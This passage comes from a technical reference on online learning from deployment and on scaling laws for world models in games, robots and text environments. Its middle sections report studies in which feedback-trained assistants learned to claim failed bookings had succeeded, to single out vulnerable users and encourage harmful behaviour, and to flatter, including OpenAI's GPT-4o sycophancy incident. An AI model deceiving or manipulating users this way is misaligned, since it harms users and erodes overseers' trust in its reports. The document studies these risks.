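*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the stable point can even be the worst model available. In a one-parameter version of the paper's example, deploying $\theta$ makes every outcome $z$ equal $0.75\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z+\theta^2/2$. For any fixed $z$, the best choice is $\theta=z$, so a developer who retrains optimally on the observed outcomes multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each round. Starting from $\theta=1$, the deployed loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches zero, the highest value it can take for any model.

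Retraining may also never converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data depend only weakly on the weights, but a language model's loss is not convex in its weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist, and restores a guarantee of stability, though not of quality, by choosing at random among several versions of the model.

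A model can also have low loss without being useful. A coding agent that keeps announcing untested fixes and correctly predicts the complaints could be stable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but finds that accurate predictions are often undesirable. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to the model and accounting for this when choosing the weights. This can lower the loss, but for an assistant it would mean favouring answers that make people easier to predict.

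### A useful answer and a predictable one

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores this way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be good. For example, a collision warning is meant to change what drivers do.

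Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a business plan is sound. Answer A points out a serious flaw, after which half of users say thanks and half argue. Answer B praises the plan, and 95% of users say thanks. Answer A is more useful. Its replies carry 1 bit of uncertainty, while those to B carry

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.29\text{ bits}.$$

Let $\phi$ be the weights that choose the answer $a$ and $\psi$ the weights that predict the reply $o$ to a conversation $x$. The expected loss is

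$$J(\phi,\psi)=\sum_a \pi_\phi(a\mid x)\sum_o P(o\mid x,a)\,\big[-\log_2 q_\psi(o\mid x,a)\big].$$

If the assistant gives answer A with probability $p$ and predicts accurately, this equals $p+0.29(1-p)$. Switching entirely from A to B would reduce it by 0.71 bits, so there is an incentive to flatter.

Observation prediction does not act on that incentive. It takes an answer the assistant has already given and a reply the user has already sent, and computes the gradient of $-\log_2 q_\psi(o\mid x,a)$. Since $\phi$ does not appear in this expression, its gradient is zero. Training moves the predictor towards 50% after A and 95% after B, and $p$ stays where it was. To push the assistant towards B, a developer would have to add the term

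$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q_\psi(o\mid x,a)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a\mid x)\big],$$

which is a policy gradient with prediction loss as the cost. In the terminology of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is present but hidden from the learner.

It may not stay hidden, because a language model uses largely the same weights to answer and to predict. An update that improves its forecast of thanks also changes the probabilities of A and B. Mathematically, this side effect need not favour B, but it could, and ECHO's collapse into easily predicted output at a high loss weight shows that it can be harmful. Separate weights would prevent the side effect, but they would also remove the benefit seen in ECHO, where the prediction loss improved the agents' actions.

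Including predictability in the reward directly restores the pressure to choose actions with predictable outcomes. Suppose A is worth 1.0 to the user and B 0.8, and the developer subtracts $c$ for each bit of surprise. B earns the higher reward once $c$ exceeds $0.2/0.71$, or about 0.28. The assistant understands both cases equally well here, and the uncertainty after A comes from the users. A developer might still add such a penalty, believing that surprise always means poor understanding.

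The developer can also introduce the pressure without adding a loss or reward, by choosing checkpoints based on their live prediction loss. Suppose two checkpoints predict equally well, but one gives A 60% of the time and the other gives it 40% of the time. Their live losses are 0.71 and 0.57 bits, so the developer releases the second. Repeating this at every release selects for flattery, even though no gradient update trains the model to flatter.

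Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection on a toy problem. A learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best forecast is zero for both. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step, which lowers the learner's future loss. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made these higher forecasts. Population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, often produced learners that did. In a simulated news service, population-based training also raised accuracy faster and changed readers' interests more.

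Scoring every checkpoint on the same recorded conversations removes this advantage, since they all then predict replies to the same answers. The recordings will need replacing as users change, and the new ones should come from a mix of model versions. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the toy problems but not in the news simulation.

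### What rewards for users' approval have done

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

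In simulated therapy conversations, some users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In that case, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

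The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data made little difference to the therapy conversations, even at 75% of the training mix, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better. This stopped the false claims in the booking task, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

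The study used small models and simulated users, some of whom behaved unrealistically, so it shows what models can learn from such a reward but not how often this happens in products. Cursor has since found milder gaming of a reward based on real programmers' behaviour.

OpenAI had already had a related problem in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, which Willison (2025)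 quotes, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release had mostly looked good. Users in a small A/B test liked the model, and no deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

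Both cases concern rewards for approval, which push a model towards answers that earn it. Neither shows that predicting replies alone produces flattery. The risk for online observation prediction comes from combining it with such rewards, as a developer probably would. A model that already predicts which users respond well to praise might need less reward training to exploit them, though this was not tested in either case.

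### Data shaped by earlier versions

A deployed model influences the data meant to correct it. Observation prediction masks the model's own answers out of the loss, but text from earlier versions re-enters the loss when a user pastes an old reply or an agent opens a file that another agent wrote. People also adapt to an assistant, and those who dislike it stop using it.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the strongest reason to think that developers can manage such a loop. Hardt assumes that part of each outcome, such as a video's quality, does not depend on the model. He proves that suitably regularised retraining converges on that part even if the model's influence is much larger. The retraining recovers the ranking of videos by quality but not the absolute numbers. That may be enough for a recommender, but a model that predicts replies needs the probabilities.

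For language models, Hardt considers training data that mix fresh real text with the latest model's output. If a fraction $\lambda$ is model output, the distance between the model's predictions $P_t$ and the real distribution $P^*$ shrinks by that factor each round:

$$P_t-P^*=\lambda^t\,(P_0-P^*).$$

With 25% fresh data, about 6% of the initial error remains after ten rounds. Without fresh data, the error never shrinks. Keeping all the old generated text makes the error shrink much more slowly. If the original dataset is the same size as each round's additions, and a quarter of each addition is real, about 59% of the error remains after ten rounds. Developers who replay old data to prevent forgetting should therefore keep track of which text a model wrote.

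These results assume unlimited data and a real source that the model does not influence. Terminal output often nearly meets the second condition, but replies to the assistant don't. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users react in ways that make the predictions look right, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) adds that errors in one model affect the data for the next, so a valid margin of error has to account for earlier deployments as well as the latest sample.

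A developer can measure some of this influence by randomly assigning a small share of users to a frozen older version. The new model then predicts the replies in both groups. Because the predictor is the same, any difference in loss comes from the conversations that the two versions produced. This is the steering effect that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. If the loss on individual replies has a standard deviation of 1 bit, detecting a difference of 0.02 bits four times out of five takes about 39,000 independent replies per group, which a large product could easily collect. But clearer answers also make replies more predictable, so the developer needs a separate measure of whether users got what they needed. The test will also miss slow changes that affect both groups, such as a shift in how people write to chatbots.

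### Evaluations of weights no longer in use

Safety evaluations describe the weights that the evaluators tested. If a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, takes two weeks and the developer updates the model every five hours, the finished report describes a version 67 updates behind the current one. The results may still be roughly right, but someone has to check whether they hold for the current version.

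*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss of certification as the main drawback of continual learning in deployment. Its method works on models that store each weight as one of a few rounded values. It makes changes too small to alter the rounding and keeps them in a separate file, so an operator can recover the tested model exactly by removing the file.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that the original tests remain valid for the updated model. In one series of their updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 8.2 points after the first task, even though every constrained weight still rounded to its released value. Limiting how far the weights move is therefore a poor substitute for testing the updated model.

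Developers can run automated tests on every version, reserve slower reviews for periodic releases, and keep a reviewed version ready to restore. This arrangement has limits. In the GPT-4o case, the automated tests missed the problem, although human testers had noticed something, and the rollback took about 24 hours, long enough for almost five updates at Cursor's pace. Behaviour that appears only with a few users is even harder to catch. Williams and colleagues point out that finding it may require conversations like those in training, which outside evaluators usually can't see.

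## Scaling laws for world models trained on fixed data

When the training records are fixed, a model can't change what it has to predict, and researchers can score every version on the same test set. Fixed data therefore offer the easiest test of one premise of Lang's hypothesis, that predictions of the results of actions keep improving with scale, as predictions of text have. Researchers have tested this premise for driving, games, robots and text.

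### Fitting the curve

Researchers usually measure a training budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Training a transformer, the network design behind most language models, takes about $C = 6ND$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The same budget can therefore train a large model on fewer tokens or a small model on more.

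To find the best choice, researchers train many sizes, track each model's loss as its compute grows, and keep the lowest loss that any size reached at each compute level. They then fit a curve to these lowest points:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-c} + E$$

If $c$ is 0.15, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above $E$ by 29%. To test the curve, researchers train a larger model that wasn't used in the fit and check whether its loss matches the curve. Different curves can fit the same small runs but diverge at larger scales, so a fit without this test is weak evidence.

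The best model at each budget also shows how to divide the compute. Its size grows as $C^a$ and its training data as $C^b$, where $a+b=1$. Reading these exponents off the best runs, called a frontier fit, requires training each model past the point where a larger one would have been the better choice. If that costs too much, researchers can assume a formula for all the training curves:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{N_c}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_c}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

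Substituting $D = C/6N$ and minimising over $N$ gives $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and $b = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This parametric fit takes less compute, but it is inaccurate if the real curves have a different shape from the one assumed.

The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness that no model can remove. In the restart example, when machines are restarted at random, the irreducible loss is 0.40 for a forecaster that isn't given their condition, and it would drop to 0.30 if the log recorded that condition. So it depends on the model's inputs as well as on the world. In practice, $E$ is estimated by extrapolation, and it also includes any error that scaling up a particular training recipe would never fix.

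### Driving and gameplay

Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), at the self-driving company Wayve, reported an early law of this kind in *GAIA-1*. They trained a 6.5-billion-parameter model on 4,700 hours of London driving to predict the next video frame from earlier frames, the car's speed and steering, and sometimes a text description. They also fitted a power law to models with 0.65 million to 650 million parameters, and it closely predicted the large model's final loss from runs that used less than a twentieth of the compute. The scaling analysis doesn't test driving.

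The paper that prompted Lang's note, *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, appeared in November 2024 and at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In it, Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft trained their world model on 8.6 years of recorded human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. The model predicts the next image from earlier images and the player's controller inputs. A separate network, the tokenizer, first turns each image into 256 or 540 tokens.

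| Prediction target | Tokens per image | Type of fit | Exponents for model size and data | Growth for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 | Frontier | 0.49 and 0.51 | Model 9.5×, data 10× |
| Next image | 256 | Parametric | 0.52 and 0.48 | Model 11×, data 9× |
| Next image | 540 | Frontier | 0.62 and 0.37 | Model 17×, data 5.5× |
| Next image | 540 | Parametric | 0.78 and 0.22 | Model 36×, data 3× |
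| Player's next action | 540 | Parametric | 0.32 and 0.68 | Model 4×, data 23× |

At 256 tokens per image, model size and data should grow together, as earlier work found for language models. At 540 tokens, more of the extra compute should go into a larger model. Both types of fit support this shift, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of two.

The 540 tokens compress the image less, so each one should be easier to predict. This reduces both the complexity of the function the model must learn and the number of examples it needs, but it isn't obvious which falls more, so the explanation is incomplete. The pattern held in further tests. On recordings of a robot arm, the exponent for model size rose as the number of tokens per image increased from 16 to 256. On the text of books, it was 0.66 with one token per character and 0.44 with GPT-2's tokenizer, which packs several characters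 into a token. A developer sizing a model for terminal logs or user replies therefore can't simply reuse exponents from another kind of data.

Predicting the player's actions favours much smaller models than predicting images, even with the same architecture and recordings. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the best size was 11 million parameters for actions and 110 million for images. Each step of play contains 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens, so the world model learns to predict 97% of the tokens and the action model 3%. Actions are also coarser targets, because a player may take the same action, such as running straight ahead, to chase an enemy, escape one or reach a checkpoint.

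Pearce and colleagues tested the 256-token law on a model with 894 million parameters, using ten times the compute of the earlier runs. The model's loss came closest to the predicted curve at about $1.6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, where its size and number of training tokens agreed well with the predicted optimal values. The loss still differed from the prediction, which they attributed to an untuned learning rate and batch size. The test therefore supports the law's prediction of how to split compute between model size and training tokens more strongly than its prediction of the loss.

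### Robots

A study from Meta in October 2026 extends the method to robots. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. A frozen image encoder turns each camera frame into a set of numerical features, and the world model predicts the next frame's features from the earlier ones and the robot's movements. The error is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual features over nine steps, so it isn't a cross-entropy loss. Its lowest values followed

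$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C} + E.$$

The exponent here changes with compute, whereas in an ordinary power law it is constant. With the constants fitted to DROID, a dataset from a real robot arm, going from $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs removes 46% of the error above the floor, and going from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ removes 67%. The fitted floor is also higher, at 0.218 instead of the 0.182 that an ordinary power law gives, so these percentages do not by themselves mean that progress is accelerating.

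Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. Its predictions were off by 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the ordinary power law. However, they had chosen the formula from four candidates because it did best on those two larger models, so they had no independent test left. The ordinary power law was also off by only about 1% of the error on DROID.

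The choice of formula matters much more when extrapolating beyond the data. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs, about ten times the compute of the largest run, the ordinary law predicts a RoboCasa error of about 0.15, while the chosen law predicts an error of at least 0.171 at any amount of compute.

The fitted floor isn't all randomness either. Zholus and colleagues tried a second recipe, in which the last phase of training used some sharper images and had the model practise predicting ten steps ahead from its own outputs instead of two. The fitted floor dropped, so part of the "irreducible" error had come from the recipe. The corpus probably accounts for more of it. It contains 6,692 hours of robot action, less than a tenth as much as the gameplay recordings, and the models went through it several times. Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to need more interaction data, and more variety in it,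 as well as more parameters. That is a good argument for collecting interaction data, but not specifically for collecting it from the model's own actions.

### Text environments

Language models that predict text environments are closer to Lang's proposal, but the evidence on them is less precise. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 to 160,000 trajectories to predict an environment's next response. It measured how often the prediction exactly matched the real response. It also let agents act in the simulated environment, then replayed their actions in the real one. The last column shows the success rate of those replays divided by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment, averaged over seven agents.

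| Environment | Trajectories at which gains level off | Exact predictions | Replay success relative to real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | About 20,000 | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (laboratory experiments) | About 20,000 | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | About 20,000 | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | About 70,000 | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calling software tools) | Still improving at 160,000 | 48.9% | Single-turn, so no replay |

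The pattern was similar for model size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of what could be learned from the three structured environments, while larger models kept improving on shopping and tool use.

These are trends rather than fitted laws, and the early saturation has some mundane causes. Accuracy on ALFWorld was already near 100%, so it had almost no room to improve. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, but exact matching counts only one of them as correct. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues also gave the model a full description of the starting state, which removes much of the uncertainty a deployed agent would face. Still, the continued gains in tool use fit the idea that interaction data are most useful where an environment's responses vary most. Users' responses are presumably among the most varied, but the experiment didn't include users.

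Larger models don't always seem to predict better. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang et al., January 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two programs for the same machine-learning task would score better, given both programs and a report on the data. Accuracy among Qwen models improved little beyond 30 billion parameters and stayed flat up to a trillion. Two reasoning models did somewhat better on the full set of 18,438 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

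This plateau doesn't contradict the other studies, because Zheng and colleagues prompted existing models without training them on the outcomes. Their five Qwen models also differed in more than size, since some were specialised for coding. There is also little room for improvement, because even running both programs and comparing their scores on validation data identifies the better one only 72.2% of the time.

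Zheng and colleagues blame the plateau on static training corpora, which pair code with trivial inputs instead of the large datasets that determine how a program performs. They recommend learning from interactive simulation, but they didn't test whether this would restore the gains from scale. *From Word to World* offers some indirect support. Without training on StableToolBench, GPT-5 matched none of its responses exactly, while the trained 7B model matched 48.9%. Exact matching exaggerates that gap, because a model that has never seen an environment's format can predict the right outcome but word it differently.

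### Why a lower loss need not mean better action

The studies that trained world models found fairly smooth gains on a fixed distribution, though some levelled off. They tested on data similar to their training data: new London roads, the same video game, unseen scenes with familiar kinds of robot, or further trajectories in the same text environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports results for two model sizes, which are too few to fit a scaling law. A world model can lose some of the gain when an agent behaves differently from those in its training data. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues trained one world model on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the replay ratio was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. An agent that keeps learning also keeps changing its behaviour, so forecasting its progress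 requires a scaling law that allows for a changing distribution.

Even on familiar data, a world model's average loss can fall while it gets worse at predicting the details an agent needs. Suppose a shopping page has 1,000 tokens, one of which shows whether the product is in stock. A new version of the model cuts the loss on the other 999 tokens from 0.10 to 0.09, but its probability for the correct stock token falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The average loss improves by about 9%, yet an agent that relies on the prediction will often make the wrong choice. The later survey of text world models by Li and colleagues describes this problem in WebShop, where a prediction can be close to the real page in wording and meaning but omit the product the agent needs. One remedy in the survey is to reward the world model when its prediction leads a reference agent to the same next action as the real page would.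 This made simulated tasks more consistent with real ones without raising exact-match accuracy.

The text environments also show that comparing a world model's accuracy across tasks is a poor way to predict how well plans made in simulation will transfer to the real environment. The model's predictions matched the real responses exactly more often in WebShop than in TextWorld, yet plans made in the simulated WebShop transferred much worse. Most of the model's apparent errors in TextWorld may have been harmless rewording, while an invented search result in WebShop can lead the agent to look for a product that doesn't exist.

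Pearce and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that loss predicts performance. They reanalysed another group's imitation agents in Atari games and NetHack, and found that lower loss went with higher reward, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in magnitude. This is less surprising given that the agents were learning to predict a skilled player's actions, so better predictions were better actions. For their own world models, they report a correlation of about 0.8 between loss and the quality of generated video, but leave performance on tasks as an open question.

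The RoboJEPA experiments test the link directly. To plan, the system samples many sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one predicted to end closest to an image of the goal. Zholus and colleagues ran this planning method in simulated kitchens with models from across the range of compute.

| Task | Compute at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target position | About $10^{20}$ FLOPs |
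| Do the same while holding an object | About $3\times10^{20}$ FLOPs |
| Reach around an obstacle | About $10^{21}$ FLOPs, levelling off near $10^{22}$ |
| Push an object towards a target | About $10^{22}$ FLOPs |

On the two simplest tasks, performance rose with compute much as the prediction error fell. This was not true of reaching around an obstacle with the original training recipe. The prediction error still fell smoothly with compute, but smaller models often beat larger ones at the task, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. Performance followed a clear trend only with the second recipe, which trained for longer predictions. The figures for the obstacle and pushing tasks come from that recipe. It also used sharper images, so the longer predictions may not fully explain the improvement.

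No model below about $10^{22}$ FLOPs succeeded at pushing an object, even though success only required moving it towards its target. The loss improved steadily and did not indicate when this ability would appear. On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model lifted an object in 50% of attempts and the 4-billion-parameter model in 30%. They picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in 27% and 21% of attempts, respectively. π0.5, a robot policy trained on demonstrations to choose actions, succeeded in 53% of attempts at this pick-and-place task, but it received text instructions and extra training on that type of robot.

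The two language-model studies test whether a predictor helps an agent, but not whether a better predictor helps more. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that proposes ten programs and runs only the one its predictor favours. It reached its best results in a sixth of the time that an agent without predictions took, even though the predictor is wrong in almost two of every five pairwise comparisons. Li and colleagues let shopping agents simulate a purchase before committing to it. GPT-4-turbo's success rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two simulations per task, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty. The world model, and therefore its loss, was the same at both limits.

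## What a scaling law for online prediction would have to measure

The scaling laws that Pearce and colleagues fitted to recorded gameplay don't apply directly to a model that learns while in use. The model's policy helps determine what it has to predict, the world changes, and the training data get older. Each can raise or lower the loss even if the model has learned nothing.

In the fleet of machines, an agent's policy can greatly change the lowest loss it can reach. Suppose two agents both know the true success rates for the machines they restart. One restarts every machine and succeeds 86% of the time, so its lowest possible loss is 0.40 nats. The other restarts only machines with a warning in the log and succeeds 59% of the time, so its lowest possible loss is 0.68 nats. The second agent forecasts just as well and leaves most healthy machines alone, but a developer comparing live losses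 would rank it far behind.

Changes in the world have a similar effect. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) trained separate 411-million-parameter models on each year of web text and tested them on every other year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so the paper subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself. The remaining loss grew steadily with the gap between training and test years. It was also larger when models predicted text newer than their training data than when they predicted older text, and a deployed model always has to predict newer text.

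Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Both did worse on recent questions in a test of scientific citations but better on recent questions in a test about the news. A model with fixed weights can therefore seem to improve or decline just because the questions changed.

Some kinds of data also lose value faster than others. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) found that, for a small language model trained on Reddit posts, 100 MB of seven-year-old text was as useful as 50 MB of current text. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) reports that posts about relationships kept their value much longer than posts about world news or politics. Similarly, logs of a basic shell command may stay useful for many years, longer than users' replies to a retired assistant.

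### Scoring each observation before training on it

The natural measure for a model that keeps learning is its predict-then-train loss. The developer scores the model on each new batch of observations, and only then trains on that batch. If $\theta_{j-1}$ are the weights before update $j$ and $\mathcal{O}_j$ is the set of new observation tokens, the loss on the batch is

$$\ell_j=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}_j|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}_j}\log p_{\theta_{j-1}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

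The model is tested on each observation before it trains on it, so memorising old logs lowers the loss only if it helps to predict new ones. Statisticians call this approach prequential, and *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) traces it to Dawid (1984). *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) points out that it also works for data whose source changes over time.

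The restart example shows why this loss is still hard to interpret. Suppose the model starts with the 64% forecast it learned from the experts' logs and then restarts every machine. Later, the share of broken machines doubles.

| Stage | Model's forecast | True success rate | Loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model begins to act | 64% | 86% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| It has learned from the results | 86% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
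| More machines break | 86% | 77% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| It has learned again | 77% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The loss ends slightly higher than it began, although the final forecast is perfect. The difference between the last two columns shows how much the model still has to learn, but outside a made-up example nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the predict-then-train loss to measure how much a model has learned. The measure adds up the loss over the training examples and subtracts the loss the final model would have on the same number of new examples. If all examples come from the same distribution and training doesn't make the model worse on average, the result can't be negative on average. For the fleet, with equal numbers of restarts at each stage, the average loss is 0.51 and the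 final loss is 0.54, so the result is about −0.03 nats per restart, as if the model had unlearned something. The measure also depends on the order of the examples, so the paper recommends using the same order in every comparison. That isn't possible when comparing agents that act differently, because each agent creates its own sequence of examples.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by scoring several models on the same new observations before any model trains on them. At the last stage, a frozen copy of the original model would still forecast 64% and have a loss of 0.58. The current model's loss is 0.04 lower, entirely because of what it has learned, since the irreducible loss is the same for both.

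*TiC-LM* (2025) provides a simpler setting for developing such a law. It gives a model 114 monthly collections of web pages one at a time, with up to 2.9 trillion training tokens in all. The model can't influence the next month's pages, so researchers can study change and forgetting without the policy affecting the data. Models trained only on new pages forgot much of the older material, and replaying older data was essential to prevent this.

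### A candidate formula

The following formula is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

$$L=E(\pi,\tau)+A\,N^{-a}+B\,(D_0+kD_1)^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size, $D_0$ is the number of static training tokens, $D_1$ is the number of interaction tokens, and $k$ is the exchange rate between the two kinds of token. The irreducible loss $E$ now depends on the policy $\pi$ and the date $\tau$, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit.

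Suppose $b=0.3$, and a developer adds 1 trillion interaction tokens to 10 trillion static ones. The last term, which is the part of the loss due to limited data, falls by 3% if $k=1$, by 19% if $k=10$ and by 51% if $k=100$. If that term was originally 0.20 nats, these reductions are about 0.006, 0.04 and 0.10 nats. In the restart example, a different policy changed the loss by more than a quarter of a nat. A change in $E$ could therefore hide the effect of even a very high exchange rate, unless the developer scores the models on the same observations.

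If $k$ is constant, interaction data act like a larger static corpus. They move the model further along the same curve but don't change the exponent $b$. To show that interaction data improve the rate of progress per unit of data, researchers would need to find that $b$ is higher for these data or that $k$ rises as they accumulate.

$k$ is unlikely to be constant. If it were, unlimited static data would shrink the last term to zero, but no number of the experts' logs can teach a model the 86% success rate. Valavi and colleagues similarly prove that old data can be worth only a limited amount of current data, however much of it a company has. They also find that the loss in value depends on the dataset's size as well as its age, so no fixed annual discount would be right. A measured $k$ therefore applies to a particular model, dataset and date.

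### What studies of transfer suggest about the exchange rate

The best-known precedent is Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. At OpenAI, they pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. They measured how much more Python the second group would have needed to reach the same loss, and called this the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

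$$D_T=k_T\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning and $k_T$ is a fitted constant, not the exchange rate. For transfer from text to Python, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

This measures the value of text in units of Python, whereas $k$ measures the value of interaction data in units of static text. Inverting one of the results gives a rough idea of the scale. For a 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was worth about 1,000 times that much Python, or 300 million characters. The text corpus contained 24 billion characters, so each character of Python was worth about 80 characters of text on average, though the model may not have needed all the text.

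The effect of model size matters more for online prediction. According to the formula, a model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much value from the same text, so the 80 drops to about 33. If interaction data behaved like Python, $k$ would also fall as models grew, and experiments on small models would overstate the benefit for large ones. Text and Python may be a poor guide, though, because a larger model can't recover information that nobody logged. Hernandez and colleagues also didn't know whether their results would apply to RL.

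*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a limit on what pretraining can provide. For $p$ pretraining tokens and $f$ fine-tuning tokens, it fits

$$L=(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta}+E.$$

As pretraining data increase, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero, but the transfer gap $G$ remains. If the first term is half the size of $G$ and $\beta=0.3$, quadrupling the fine-tuning data would lower the loss slightly more than unlimited pretraining could, so no amount of extra pretraining data would match that increase.

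*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) comes closest to the candidate formula. It fits a law to 774 training runs in many languages. The law has a single effective-data term, which gives each source language its own weight and counts repeated text for less. Using separate weights for the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target language raised $R^2$ on unseen language mixtures from 0.66 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit. A law for interaction data would probably also need separate weights for terminals, web pages and people.

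Some of those weights might be negative. Longpre and colleagues score how training on one language affects learning of another, where zero means no effect. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so training on a second language usually interfered with the first.

The published evidence on interaction data is thinner. *Echo: Learning from Experience Data via User-Driven Refinement* (2026), a different project from Microsoft's ECHO, found that results on Python kept improving as the experience data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 samples. It measured improvement by text overlap. The scaling test varied only the amount of experience data, so it doesn't show how that data trades off against other factors. Dong and colleagues also argue that "the broader the deployment, the richer the signal", but they don't offer a law relating the two.

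### EdgeBench

The closest published law for learning from an environment comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team. It covers 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and draws on about 38,000 recorded hours of agents working on them. Human experts took an average of 57 hours per task. In the main experiment, five models made three 12-hour attempts at each task. The models could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback.

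Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score closely followed

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

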